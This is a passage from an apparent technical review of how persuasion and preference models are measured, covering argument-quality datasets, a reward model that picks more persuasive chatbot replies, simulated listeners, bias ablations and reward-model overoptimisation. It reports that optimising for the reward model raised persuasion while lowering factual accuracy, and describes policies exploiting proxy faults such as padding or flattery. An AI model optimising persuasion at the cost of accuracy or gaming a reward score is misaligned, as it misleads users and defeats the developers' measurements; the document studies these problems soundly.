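| SwanRank | 5,375 | 0.19 | **0.48** | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| IBM-ArgQ | 5,300 | 0.23 | 0.28 | **0.34** | 0.39 |
| IBM-Rank | 30,497 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 | **0.48** |
| The other three datasets | varies | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The model trained on SwanRank reached only 0.08 on IBM-Rank, while the one trained on IBM-ArgQ reached 0.39. The two training datasets are almost the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. Fromm and colleagues attribute it to the source of the arguments, which was debate websites for SwanRank and paid contributors for both IBM datasets. But the IBM datasets also share a rating question, and they may share topics if the researchers separated topics only within each dataset.

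Models can transfer between datasets even when the annotators were asked different rating questions. The model trained on UKPConvArg, where annotators judged convincingness, came within 0.05 of the model trained on SwanRank itself, despite having a fifth as much data. However, SwanRank covers only four topics, so each test split can contain very few of them.

Training on the other three datasets worked about as well as training on the target dataset, or better. On IBM-Rank, adding the two debate-website datasets to IBM-ArgQ raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.47, although training on either of the two alone had been nearly useless there. Fromm and colleagues recommend pooling all the available datasets. This is sensible, but the increase is surprising enough that it is worth repeating the experiment, especially as the paper lists about 500 more training arguments for the combined model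 than the three datasets contain.

The figures for UKPConvArg may be low partly because of how researchers calculated its scores. They turned the pairwise choices into a network and scored each argument with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. An argument's PageRank score depends on the other arguments in its network, so scores from different topics may not be comparable. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.49 for the UKP ranking data, using a different model, different cross-validation and weighted correlations. Calculating the correlation within each topic and then averaging would show whether pooling topics lowers the result.

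*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) describes a model intended to score how persuasive text from new language models is. Annotators compared a text with a paraphrase and marked one as marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. The researchers converted these answers to numbers and trained a model to predict them, so that swapping the two texts reverses the sign of the score. An average near zero can mean either that the texts are equally persuasive or that annotators disagreed strongly.

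The researchers tested their model with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This test supports the intended use only if the language models in each test set are absent from the training data. Even then, a drop in accuracy would be hard to explain, because each language model worked from different source texts and had different annotators.

### From belief change to online victories

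Hoang and colleagues tested whether a model of belief change predicts deltas. They began with Truth Wins, a dataset of short messages that participants had written to persuade people or attract attention. Ten people rated each message on measures such as how interesting it was, how truthful it was and how likely they were to share it. They also reported their beliefs before and after reading. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the average change in belief from the ratings.

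Winning Arguments had no human ratings, so three language models rated its replies on the same qualities. The researchers put these ratings into the regression and counted a reply as persuasive if its predicted belief change exceeded a threshold they tuned on Winning Arguments' training data. They also trained a classifier on Winning Arguments itself, using the ratings and the regression's predictions. The table gives percentage accuracy, where chance is 50%.

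| Language model | Asked directly which reply won | Belief-change regression from Truth Wins | Classifier trained on Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.9 | 63.8 | 82.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7 | 58.2 | 72.6 |

The regression did better than chance but 14 to 19 points worse than the classifier. Hoang and colleagues conclude that such models transfer poorly between domains, and stress that belief change differs from a publicly acknowledged victory. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from that difference, because the topics, writers, readers and source of the ratings all changed at the same time. A linear formula may also be too simple for either dataset.

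The classifier's accuracy needs checking before anyone treats it as the standard to reach. Gemma was right 57% of the time when it chose the winner itself, but the classifier reached 82% accuracy using Gemma's ratings. The paper describes the replies given to the rating models as "one labeled positive, one negative". If those labels appeared in the prompt, or the winning reply always came first, the ratings could have revealed which reply won. That would inflate the regression's results as well. Repeating the ratings with hidden labels and a random order would settle this with little effort.

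A cleaner test would measure all three targets on the same texts. Researchers could show new readers several hundred pairs of Winning Arguments replies, measure their beliefs before and after, and ask them which reply was more convincing. If the delta-winning reply also changed more minds in only 55% of pairs, even a perfect model of deltas would predict belief change poorly.

### The ceiling set by differences between people

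Belief change is a noisy target, because most of the variation comes from the person and not the message. Let y be one person's change in belief, m the message's average effect on everyone, and e everything else, including the person's starting opinion, attention and mood:

$$y = m + e$$

Suppose m accounts for 4% of the variance in y. If researchers assign messages at random, m and e are uncorrelated. A perfect model of messages would output m itself, and its correlation with individual changes would be

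$$\text{corr}(m, y) = \frac{\text{SD}(m)}{\text{SD}(y)} = \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$$

The perfect model's pairwise accuracy would also look poor. If m and e follow normal distributions, the model would correctly predict which of two people who read different messages changed more only about 56% of the time.

Averaging over many readers removes most of this noise. If n people read each message, the highest possible correlation between a message score and the average change is

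$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.96/n}}$$

The highest achievable correlation with the average change per message is 0.54 with 10 readers per message and 0.90 with 100. A correlation of 0.15 could therefore be excellent for individual changes but would be poor for averages over 100 readers. Researchers need to report how many people read each message and preferably estimate the ceiling from their own data, since the 4% used here is only an illustration.

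A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with individual changes can still be very useful. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model perfectly predicts each message's average effect, those average effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. Using the model to pick the best of 12 messages would then gain about 6.5 points over a random choice.

Adding information about the reader can raise the correlation above 0.2 even if the model gets no better at predicting which messages persuade. People who start out opposed can shift further towards the message's position, so a model given their starting opinion can predict part of e. Researchers can measure how much the message itself improves predictions by comparing the model with one that receives the same information about the reader but not the message.

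### A reward model for political persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a learned model can identify text that changes beliefs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations about 707 political issues to predict belief change at each turn from the conversation so far. In later experiments, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and this reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

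The researchers tested this selection on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Each chatbot had only the reward model, only the fine-tuning, both or neither.

| Change made to the Llama chatbots | Effect on persuasion, points | Effect on share of accurate claims, points |
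|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 | +4.89 |

The gain from the reward model is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the gain from fine-tuning could easily be (p = 0.23). Selection with the reward model raised the smaller chatbot's effect from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Conversations averaged seven turns, so the gain was about a third of a point per turn. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in a test of individual predictions, but randomly assigning thousands of participants made it measurable.

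The advantage was smaller for chatbots that commercial developers had already trained extensively. It was −0.08 points in the second study (p = 0.86) and +0.80 in the third (p < 0.001), or +0.63 with the two combined. The reward model selected from 20 candidates in the third study instead of 12, but that should increase the benefit of selection by only about 15%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these chatbots write more consistent replies, which leave less to choose between.

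These results don't show that the reward model works on new topics. The second and third studies used the same 697 issue positions as the second round of the first study, which supplied much of the training data. The reward model could have learned which facts persuade people on each issue and then scored candidates higher for including them.

The participants were probably new people, since the paper gets its total of 76,977 by adding the three studies' samples together. But they came from the same population, English-speaking UK adults recruited through the website Prolific over about five months. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people in other countries or people who would never join a paid survey.

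It is less clear whether the Llama chatbots were new persuaders. The main text describes the training conversations as being with GPT-4o, but according to the methods section they came from both rounds of the first study. The first round compared 13 chatbots, including several versions of Llama 3. The 2.32-point gain is good evidence of transfer to a different persuader if all the training conversations were with GPT-4o, but weaker evidence if some were with Llama.

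The reward model also received personal information, such as age, party and initial opinion, for about half of the training conversations. In the later studies, the researchers randomised whether it received this information when choosing replies. Across this and the other personalisation methods, the average benefit was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. Perhaps the same replies work best for most people in this population, or the models couldn't make much use of the information. The first explanation would be encouraging for transfer to new individuals, but the data don't distinguish between the two.

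Belief change can't be the only measure of a persuasive text, because a developer who tested only for it would have missed the loss of accuracy. Selection added 1.15 factual claims to the average Llama conversation, and a smaller share of the claims were accurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama chatbot to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

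A direct test of new topics would remove a random fifth of the subtopics from the reward model's training data, then measure the gain from selection on both familiar and unfamiliar subtopics. If opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for participants' initial opinions, and each of the four groups had 5,000 participants, the difference between the two gains would have a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. That is precise enough to detect whether a 2.3-point gain disappears on new topics, but barely precise enough to detect whether it halves.

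### Likes and donations

Researchers have also used behaviour as a sign of persuasion. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced PersuasionBench, an early large-scale benchmark based on likes. The researchers collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company posted within 45 days of each other, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict which received more likes. The model was right on 80.9% of randomly chosen pairs, 78.2% of pairs from later dates and 77.3% of pairs from company accounts not in the training data.

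The random split is the weakest test, because one tweet can appear in up to 20 pairs. The test on later dates shows that the model's knowledge didn't go out of date immediately. The test on new accounts is the most demanding, because it changes both the persuader and the audience, since companies have different followers. Singh and colleagues also deliberately trained a model on both the training and test data. It scored 81.2% on the new accounts, so unfamiliarity seems to have lowered the original model's score by only about 4 points.

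These results all concern likes on corporate tweets, and a person can like a joke about a phone without wanting to buy the phone. Singh and colleagues therefore tested their models on other tasks and concluded that persuasive skill carries over between domains. Some of their evidence is weak. When they asked models to sort a company's blog posts into low, medium and high reading time, their best model scored 50.9%. They compare this with a chance score of 33%, but half the posts were in the medium group, so always answering "medium" would score about 50%.

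Another of their tests used opinions that Anthropic had collected before and after people read an AI-written argument. Given a participant's initial opinion and the argument, the models predicted the final opinion on a seven-point scale. The rank correlation was 0.47 for the researchers' model and 0.51 for GPT-4o. These figures are well above 0.2, but final opinions usually resemble initial ones. If initial opinions had a standard deviation of 1.5, and changes in opinion were independent of them with a standard deviation of 0.5, predicting no change would give a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Only a comparison with that baseline could show that the models had learned anything about persuasion.

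Donations are closer to what a persuader wants. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) trained three models on 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give to Save the Children. In five-fold cross-validation, the models explained 15.5% of the variance in the amount given, 6.3% in whether the person changed their mind between agreeing and paying, and 1.5% in whether they agreed to donate, which was not distinguishable from zero.

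The cross-validation tests new conversations about one charity, so it provides no evidence about other causes. The 15.5% also doesn't measure how persuasive the messages were, because the donation model read the whole conversation, including the potential donor's replies. If a person offers two dollars during the conversation, that largely reveals what they will donate. Predicting the donation from the persuader's messages alone would be a better test, and the result would probably be much lower.

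### Simulated listeners

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers train persuaders on language models that play the listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated conversations about subjects such as healthcare and personal finance. Each listener has a hidden profile, which might make it resist a proposal that threatens its identity or independence. It follows written rules about how to react. For example, it becomes permanently resistant to a tactic if the persuader uses it more than twice without progress.

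After every turn, the researchers ask a temporary copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and average the three results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The persuader's reward for turn t is

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If B rises from −0.4 to 0, the reward is 0.2. The persuader also receives a final reward that depends on the listener's decision and on a language model's assessment of the persuader's strategy.

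Even in a simulation, a persuader could learn to make listeners receptive without getting them to agree. A persuader trained only on changes in B won full acceptance in 19.2% of test conversations, compared with 52.5% for one trained on both rewards. Giving changes in B twice as much weight left listeners with similar final belief scores but reduced full acceptance to 30%.

Liu and colleagues trained the persuader on one listener, Qwen3-14B, and tested it on two others. In 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B 52% of the time, from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45%. With so few scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points, so the drop from 52% to 45% could be chance. The trained persuader beat the untrained ones with every listener, so it probably had not just found a weakness peculiar to Qwen3-14B.

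However, this tests the persuader on new language models following the same rules, not on new kinds of people. A persuader that has learned to vary its tactics and offer a concrete plan will do well with any listener whose instructions reward those things. The test doesn't show whether people respond in the same way, and Liu and colleagues say that transfer to humans remains an open question.

Simulated listeners can also behave in ways that no donor would. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the persuader asks how much the simulated donor would like to give. The donor responds as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether two dollars would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that could feed, but the system records the reply as an offer to donate. The results for the study's trained persuader depend on simulated donors like this one and on predicted rewards, with no check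 by human participants.

Apart from its lower price, simulation's one real advantage is that a researcher can reset a simulated listener and show it a different message, which removes the differences between people that make human data so noisy. This makes simulation useful for finding faults in a persuader or narrowing down thousands of messages. But the precision doesn't help if the simulated listener's responses consistently favour messages that don't persuade people.

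Researchers can test whether simulated listeners predict what persuades people by giving them messages whose effects on people have already been measured. With 100 messages on topics not used to design the simulation, and 100 human readers for each, a perfect ranking of the messages would correlate with the human averages at about 0.9 under the 4% assumption. A simulated listener that reached 0.6 would capture much of what persuades people, and researchers could reasonably use it for the first round of selection. At 0.1, success with simulated listeners would be almost no evidence of success with people, even if researchers used many different language models as listeners.

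## What do ablations show about what the score depends on?

Before Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench's story pairs for length, the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of them. A rule that always picks the longer story would have scored 65.25%. They sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and balanced each group. The rule now scores about 50%, and so does a subtler one, such as picking the longer story unless it is more than 300 words longer.

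A held-out test can't replace this check, because the preferred story also tends to be longer in pairs held out from the same source. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs where the preferred story is longer and 50% of pairs where it is shorter. It would score 76% on the original mix of pairs and 70% on a balanced one. The extra 6 points come from using length as a shortcut, which works in both the training data and the test data.

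Other surface features can be checked in the same way. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether preference models adapt to individual users, trains simple classifiers on stylistic features alone to see whether style predicts the preferred response. If such a classifier beats chance, a preference model could be using style too, but the result doesn't show that it is.

To find out what a particular model uses, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or change one component and measure the effect on the result.

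| Change | Question it answers | When the change is made |
|---|---|---|
| Score by length alone | How well does a rule do if it ignores the words? | No training needed |
| Hide or swap the prompt | Does the score depend on what the writer was asked for? | At test time, or in training too |
| Shuffle or reverse the labels | Does the accuracy come from the recorded preferences? | In training |
| Rewrite a text but keep its meaning | Does the score depend on wording, format or length? | At test time |
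| Remove a data source or filter | Which data made the model better or worse? | In training |
| Change the base model | How much comes from what the model knew before preference training? | In training |

### LitBench without its filters

Fein and colleagues tested their filtering by training scalar models on two larger, less filtered sets. All the models started from Llama 3.2 1B and were tested on the balanced LitBench set.

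| Training set | Pairs | Winner posted later | At least 10 upvotes per story | Balanced for length | Accuracy levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired by upvotes | 395,000 | No | Yes | No | About 65% |
| Paired by upvotes and time | 1.03 million | Yes | Apparently not | No | About 70% |
| LitBench | 43,827 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher than either |

The smallest set gave the best model, so better labels mattered more than having up to 23 times as many pairs. The model that levelled off at 70% also preferred the longer story in most pairs, which would have raised its score on an unbalanced test. (The 65% in the first row has no connection with the 65.25% for the length rule, which no longer works on this test.)

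The experiment can't show how much each filter contributed. The second set adds the rule about posting times but seems to drop the ten-vote minimum, and it is 2.6 times as large as the first. LitBench's own set restores the minimum, balances length and contains fewer pairs. A better-controlled version would train on sets of 43,827 pairs that differ in only one filter, and repeat each training run several times.

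### Prompts and labels

A researcher can test whether a score depends on the prompt by blanking it out or replacing it with one from another item. If accuracy barely changes, the model is scoring the responses without using the prompt. This is a serious fault in a chatbot's reward model, which should score a plain answer to the question above an elegant answer to a different one. It may be harmless when both responses are stories written for the same prompt, since much of what makes a story good doesn't depend on the prompt.

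The Focus items in RewardBench 2 resemble a prompt swap. Malik and colleagues had a language model make small changes to users' prompts and used the answers to the changed prompts as the wrong responses. In one item, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. All four responses could be equally well written, so a model should need the prompt to choose between them. Hiding the prompt would test this. Accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance would mean that the responses themselves contain clues to the right answer, perhaps because real users' prompts and a language model's rewrites lead to different kinds of writing.

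Shuffling the training labels tests the whole procedure. Once the labels have no connection with the texts, average accuracy should fall to 50%. If it stays higher, something else is revealing the answer, such as a file that always lists the preferred text first. One shuffled run isn't enough, because a model trained on random labels can learn by chance to score long texts higher. On LitBench's unbalanced pairs, that could push its accuracy towards 65%, or towards 35% if it learned to score short texts higher.

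Training on flipped labels should reverse the model's preferences. Malik and colleagues trained one of their flipped-label controls with the same base model, learning rate and number of epochs as a normal model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels | 78.8 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Flipped labels | 21.9 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
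| Sum | 100.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.8 |

All four columns add up to close to 100, as they would if the second model preferred the opposite text in every pair. The direction of the model's preferences therefore comes from the labels, not its base model. But reversing the labels also reverses any shortcut in them, so this result doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise quality or something correlated with it.

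### Separating style from correctness

RM-Bench tests for one such shortcut by varying style and correctness separately. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In the "easy" ones, the right answer does, and in the "normal" ones, the styles match. The table gives percentage accuracies for four of the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
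|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts an accuracy of p into a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between the right and wrong answers. The Skywork model's accuracies give a gap of 1.08 when the styles match, 2.09 when style favours the right answer and −0.14 when it favours the wrong one. Elaborate style therefore shifts the gap by 1.0 to 1.2, about as much as being right does. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats all prompts alike.

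Style matters most when a model can't judge the content. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, and its average over all nine comparisons was also low in those subjects, at 60.6% and 54.5%. The subjects also differ in how much the style changes. Between the concise and detailed versions, right answers grow from 40 to 351 tokens in the chat items but only from 503 to 628 in the code items. Comparing subjects therefore doesn't show where a model is most sensitive to a given amount of extra text.

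RM-Mistral depends heavily on style, so a bias toward longer text may explain some of its 62.6% accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, where the preferred texts were longer on average. SOLAR, a chatbot used as an implicit reward model, has the opposite bias and does better when the right answer is plainer.

More recent models can have this opposite bias too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). A model that ignores length should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded.

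None of the five did. An older model built on DeBERTa chose the right answer only at chance when it was of ordinary length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the right answer when it was padded, even though their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Readers may well dislike a 477-word solution to a simple sum, but they should still prefer it to a wrong one. A test only for a preference for longer text would miss the newer models' bias against padded answers.

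The same study found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". This could matter for writing that needs careful qualifications, although the experiment used questions with known answers.

### Rewriting without changing the meaning

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should leave the preferred response unchanged. Some changes are realistic, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are deliberately odd, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text or writing the prompt in a simple cipher. They tested seven scalar models and three generative judges, and both kinds lost accuracy. The scalar model that did best on the original items was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

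One ablation swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics items, so that the wrong answers were boxed instead of the right ones. In one case, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. This shows that the models rely on the format, but the swap makes the format misleading rather than removing its influence. If format shifts the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores by the same amount in either direction, accuracy would be about 88% when both answers use the same format.

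Wu and colleagues also tried to make a model less sensitive to wording. They had a language model paraphrase each training response, and added a penalty to the loss whenever the original and the paraphrase received different scores:

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model's accuracy, in percent, with that of a standard model.

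| RewardBench category | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy between original and altered items on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. However, more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, and accuracy on the altered items rose by only 3.6 points. On Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both sets. The drop is a poor measure by itself, because a model that always guesses would have no drop. They do argue that overfitting may inflate accuracy on the original items, which would make accuracy on the altered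 items the better guide.

The experiment's control was a third model trained on the same paraphrases, used as ordinary training examples without the penalty. It scored 0.5 to 3.1 points lower on altered items than the model with the penalty, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

As with the paraphrased UltraFeedback responses, the original labels may be wrong after a rewrite, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of their automatic rewrites. For a test of writing quality, new readers should judge a few hundred of the rewritten pairs, and the researcher should drop any pair where their preference differs from the original label.

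Paraphrasing affects some models' judgements more than others'. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that preferences on its items held when a language model rewrote every response. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a robot's actions against a written instruction, and found that those trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable than general-purpose ones. It also found that some models were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded, while others gave stable verdicts that were consistently wrong.

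### Changing the training data and the base model

Malik and colleagues trained 120 preference models with different base models, training data and settings. The next table shows RewardBench 2 results for three of the base models, with one column for each training set: the Tulu mix of 270,000 pairs, Skywork's 80,000 pairs, and both together.

| Base model | Average: Tulu | Average: Skywork | Average: both | Maths: Tulu | Maths: Skywork | Maths: both |
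|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

The researchers conclude that the base model matters far more than the training data in mathematics. Models built on Qwen did best, and with both datasets the Qwen model even beat one built on Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 69.9%. Qwen's chatbots are also strong at mathematics, so the preference model's ability probably comes from its base model. Factuality, safety and Focus depended more on the training data.

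The base model's earlier training also affects the score. With both datasets, a preference model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9% if it started from the raw language model and 72.8% if it started from the version trained as a chatbot. For Qwen, the figures were 68.2% and 73.3%. A developer who reuses a successful dataset with a different base model may therefore get quite different results.

Qwen's lead over Llama in mathematics appears to depend on Skywork's data mostly because of which run was reported. The lead is only 0.6 points with Tulu's data alone, but each row shows only the run with the best overall average for that combination. For Qwen with Tulu's data, this was a two-epoch run that averaged 63.7%. A one-epoch run averaged 63.4% but scored 70.5% in mathematics, 6 points (11 of the 183 questions) higher than the two-epoch run.

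Repeated training runs show how large a difference in score chance alone can produce. Two of Malik and colleagues' models with the same settings scored 60.0% and 58.9% on RewardBench 2, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.8 points, though two runs give only a crude estimate. With that estimate, if each version in an ablation is trained once, the difference between two versions has a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points. Many published ablations report smaller differences from single runs. Training each version five times would narrow the interval to about ±1 point.

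The benefit of combining the datasets also depends on the base model. Adding Tulu's data to Skywork's raised the average by 1.5 points for Tulu 3 8B SFT, 2.3 for Llama and 8.8 for Qwen. About 5 of Qwen's 8.8 points come from the 102 questions with several right answers, so the size of its gain is uncertain. Even so, a developer who trained Llama and Qwen on either dataset alone would have seen Llama ahead by about 6 points, whereas Qwen is slightly ahead when both are trained on the combined set. The combined set is also larger than either part, so the gains may come from having more data as well as more varied data.

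### Removing something after training

Hiding an input from a finished model shows how much that model relies on it, while retraining without the input shows how well a model could do without ever having it. The results can differ greatly because a retrained model can learn to use other information, whereas the finished model is being tested on data unlike anything it was trained on.

In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested four implicit reward models with and without the reference model that their scores normally use. Without it, average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. These models need the reference, since they were trained with one, but the test doesn't show how well a model designed to work without one would do.

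Researchers can also remove a feature from inside a finished model. To do this for length, the 2026 study by Fein and colleagues averages the model's internal representations of padded right answers, subtracts the average for ordinary right answers, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents padding. The method then removes that direction from the representation h of any new text:

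$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the direction p from h changes the score by −(p · h)(u · p), where u is the scoring layer's weights. The correction is therefore large only when the text has a lot of the feature and the scoring layer gives the feature a lot of weight. The correction greatly reduced the effect of padding without lowering accuracy on ordinary answers, which is good evidence that much of the length bias depends on this one direction. The same method did not work well for sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user) or for a preference for particular language models' styles. The researchers suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with each other, so correcting one may only shift the bias to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about the same concern.

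### When two components do the same job

Removing one component at a time can make both of two overlapping components look unimportant. Suppose the preferred texts in a test set tend to be longer and also tend to have headings. A researcher removes the headings, matches the lengths, or does both, and gets these accuracies:

| | Headings kept | Headings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths unchanged | 75% | 74% |
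| Lengths matched | 73% | 60% |

Removing the headings lowers the score from 75 to 74, and matching the lengths instead lowers it to 73, so adding the two effects would give an estimate of about 3 points for style. Doing both lowers the score to 60, a drop of 15 points. The headings are worth 1 point when the model can also use length, and 13 points (73 − 60) when it can't. The 12-point difference is the interaction, which can be measured only by also testing the model with both cues removed.

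RM-Bench can't be used to test every combination of length and formatting, because it has no concise responses with formatting. Adding them would show whether length and formatting can substitute for each other. Overlap between datasets can also make ablations misleading. If two datasets teach a model the same thing, removing either one alone may not lower the score, but a developer who then removes both could lower it substantially.

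Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten components would need 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions. Researchers can instead test combinations of the components most likely to overlap, such as length and formatting, or two datasets labelled by the same language model.

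## Does accuracy on a fixed test predict what happens when text is optimised for the score?

Held-out tests and ablations use texts collected without regard to the preference model's scores, but optimising text for the score selects partly for texts that the model overrates. The wider the search, the more the result depends on the few texts the model scores highest, and average accuracy over all pairs is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy on those texts.

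Suppose a chatbot writes eight answers to a question, four right and four wrong, and two preference models rank them. The first model puts three right answers at the top and the fourth at the bottom. The second puts a wrong answer at the top, followed by the four right ones and then the other three wrong ones. Each model ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 12 of the 16 right-wrong pairs, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The table shows the chance of getting a right answer if the developer draws some of the eight at random and keeps the one the model ranks highest.

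| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Second model | 50% | 64% | 50% | 0% |

The models tie when there are two answers to choose from, because pairwise accuracy completely determines the result. With eight answers, only the top-ranked one matters, and the second model always ranks a wrong answer first.

A fixed test can also miss a rare fault. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as flattering the reader, that the model scores above everything else. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the trick can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers will get the trick 9.5% of the time, or 63% of the time with 1,000 answers.

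### How developers optimise for a score

In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers to a prompt, the preference model scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. The generator doesn't change, so it could have written any of these answers without the preference model.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, or policy. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the preference model scores the answers. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and repeats the cycle with new answers. After many cycles, the policy may write text that the original policy would almost never have produced and that no test set contained.

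Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}, \qquad \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Both averages are over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. At a divergence of 2, the trained policy's answers are typically about e², or 7.4, times as likely as they were under the starting policy. If no scores tie, best-of-N sampling has a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.8 for N = 5 and 1.8 for N = 16.

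Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the order of the preference model's scores. For each prompt, the preference model labels one answer as chosen and another as rejected. The policy trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using its own implicit reward as the score. In offline DPO the pairs stay fixed, while in online DPO the policy generates answers for new pairs as it trains.

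### Overoptimisation

In the standard experiment on overoptimisation, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They optimised policies for the score of a second, "proxy" model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then declined, and the decline marked the start of overoptimisation.

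For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The constants α and β depend on the preference model's size and the amount of data it was trained on (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it peaks at a divergence of about 7.4, after a gain of 1.36, and falls back to its starting value at a divergence of about 55.

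Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the text and to overoptimise it, but the two methods gave similar gold scores for a given proxy score. Larger policies wrote better text and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so it didn't prevent overoptimisation.

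A gold model can label any number of texts, but it can share the proxy's faults. If both models score long answers too highly, a policy that learns to pad its answers will seem to improve by both measures.

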